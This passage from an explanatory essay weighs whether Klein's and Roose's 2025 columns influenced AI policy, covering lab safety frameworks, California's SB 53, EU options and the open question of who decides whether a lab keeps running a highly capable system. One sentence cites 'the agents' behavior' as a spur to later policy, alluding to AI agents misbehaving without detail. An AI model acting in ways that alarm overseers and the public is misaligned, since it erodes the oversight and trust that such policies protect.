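In March 2025, a lab that had built a system able to do almost any cognitive task was not required to tell anyone. If it had told the White House, officials could have asked to test the system, but would have had to improvise after that.

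At the end of 2026, governments would be better informed. The lab would have published a safety framework, as California requires, and might have an auditor and a board committee. The European Commission could try to keep the system off the EU market. Clayton would be the obvious person to take the call. Congress has a new AI safety caucus that plans to advise members when something goes wrong.

But no government has said publicly who would decide whether the lab could keep running the system, what test result would lead the government to intervene, or how the public would share in the profits. Classified plans may exist, and a sensible government might keep some details secret from its rivals. Most of these questions concern the government's own citizens, though, and secret answers wouldn't help employers, schools or workers prepare. Roose's claim has held up best in the sense that governments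 have built some parts of a plan since he wrote but still haven't announced the decisions Klein was asking about.

### Whether the columns made a difference

Ball told Statecraft that everyone in the Trump White House still reads the Times, and that "we cared, and we noticed" how it covered the Action Plan. This shows that Klein and Roose could reach the people they were writing about, but not that they changed anyone's mind.

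Buchanan told ChinaTalk that an article Roose wrote in 2023 had brought AI to the attention of many people without a technical background. He didn't credit the 2025 column, or his own interview with Klein, with a similar effect.

The dates also suggest that the columns did not play a large role in these policies. Trump ordered the Action Plan in January 2025, six weeks before Klein's episode. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had already introduced a stricter AI safety bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The accord and the task force came a year and a half after the columns, when the agents' behavior and voters' anger about data centers gave politicians much more pressing reasons to act. The columns may have made the subject respectable for people who later worked on it, but no official quoted here has named them as a reason for a policy.
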